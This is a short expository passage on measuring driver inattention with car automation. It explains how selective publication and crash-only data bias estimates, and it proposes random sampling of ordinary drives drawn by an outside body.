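A company can make its drivers look attentive by publishing selectively, without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs six analyses, perhaps for different software versions, and the true increase in looking away is 4 percentage points in each. If every estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the smallest of the six will average about 0.2 points. Publishing only that estimate would hide almost all of the complacency, even though the analysis itself was sound.

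Crash reports and investigations have the opposite problem, because they cover only drives that went wrong. Suppose drivers are seriously inattentive for 5% of the time with automation on, and a crash is ten times as likely during that time. Drivers will then be seriously inattentive in about 34% of crashes with automation on. Treating that figure as the share of ordinary driving time would overstate inattention about sevenfold.

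Crash reports can show how inattention and system failures combine, and they may be the only record of rare failures. To estimate how common complacency is, researchers also need a random sample of uneventful driving from the same cars, with the automation on and off. Manufacturers are best placed to supply the data, and an outside body could draw the sample so that the company does not choose which drives to release.
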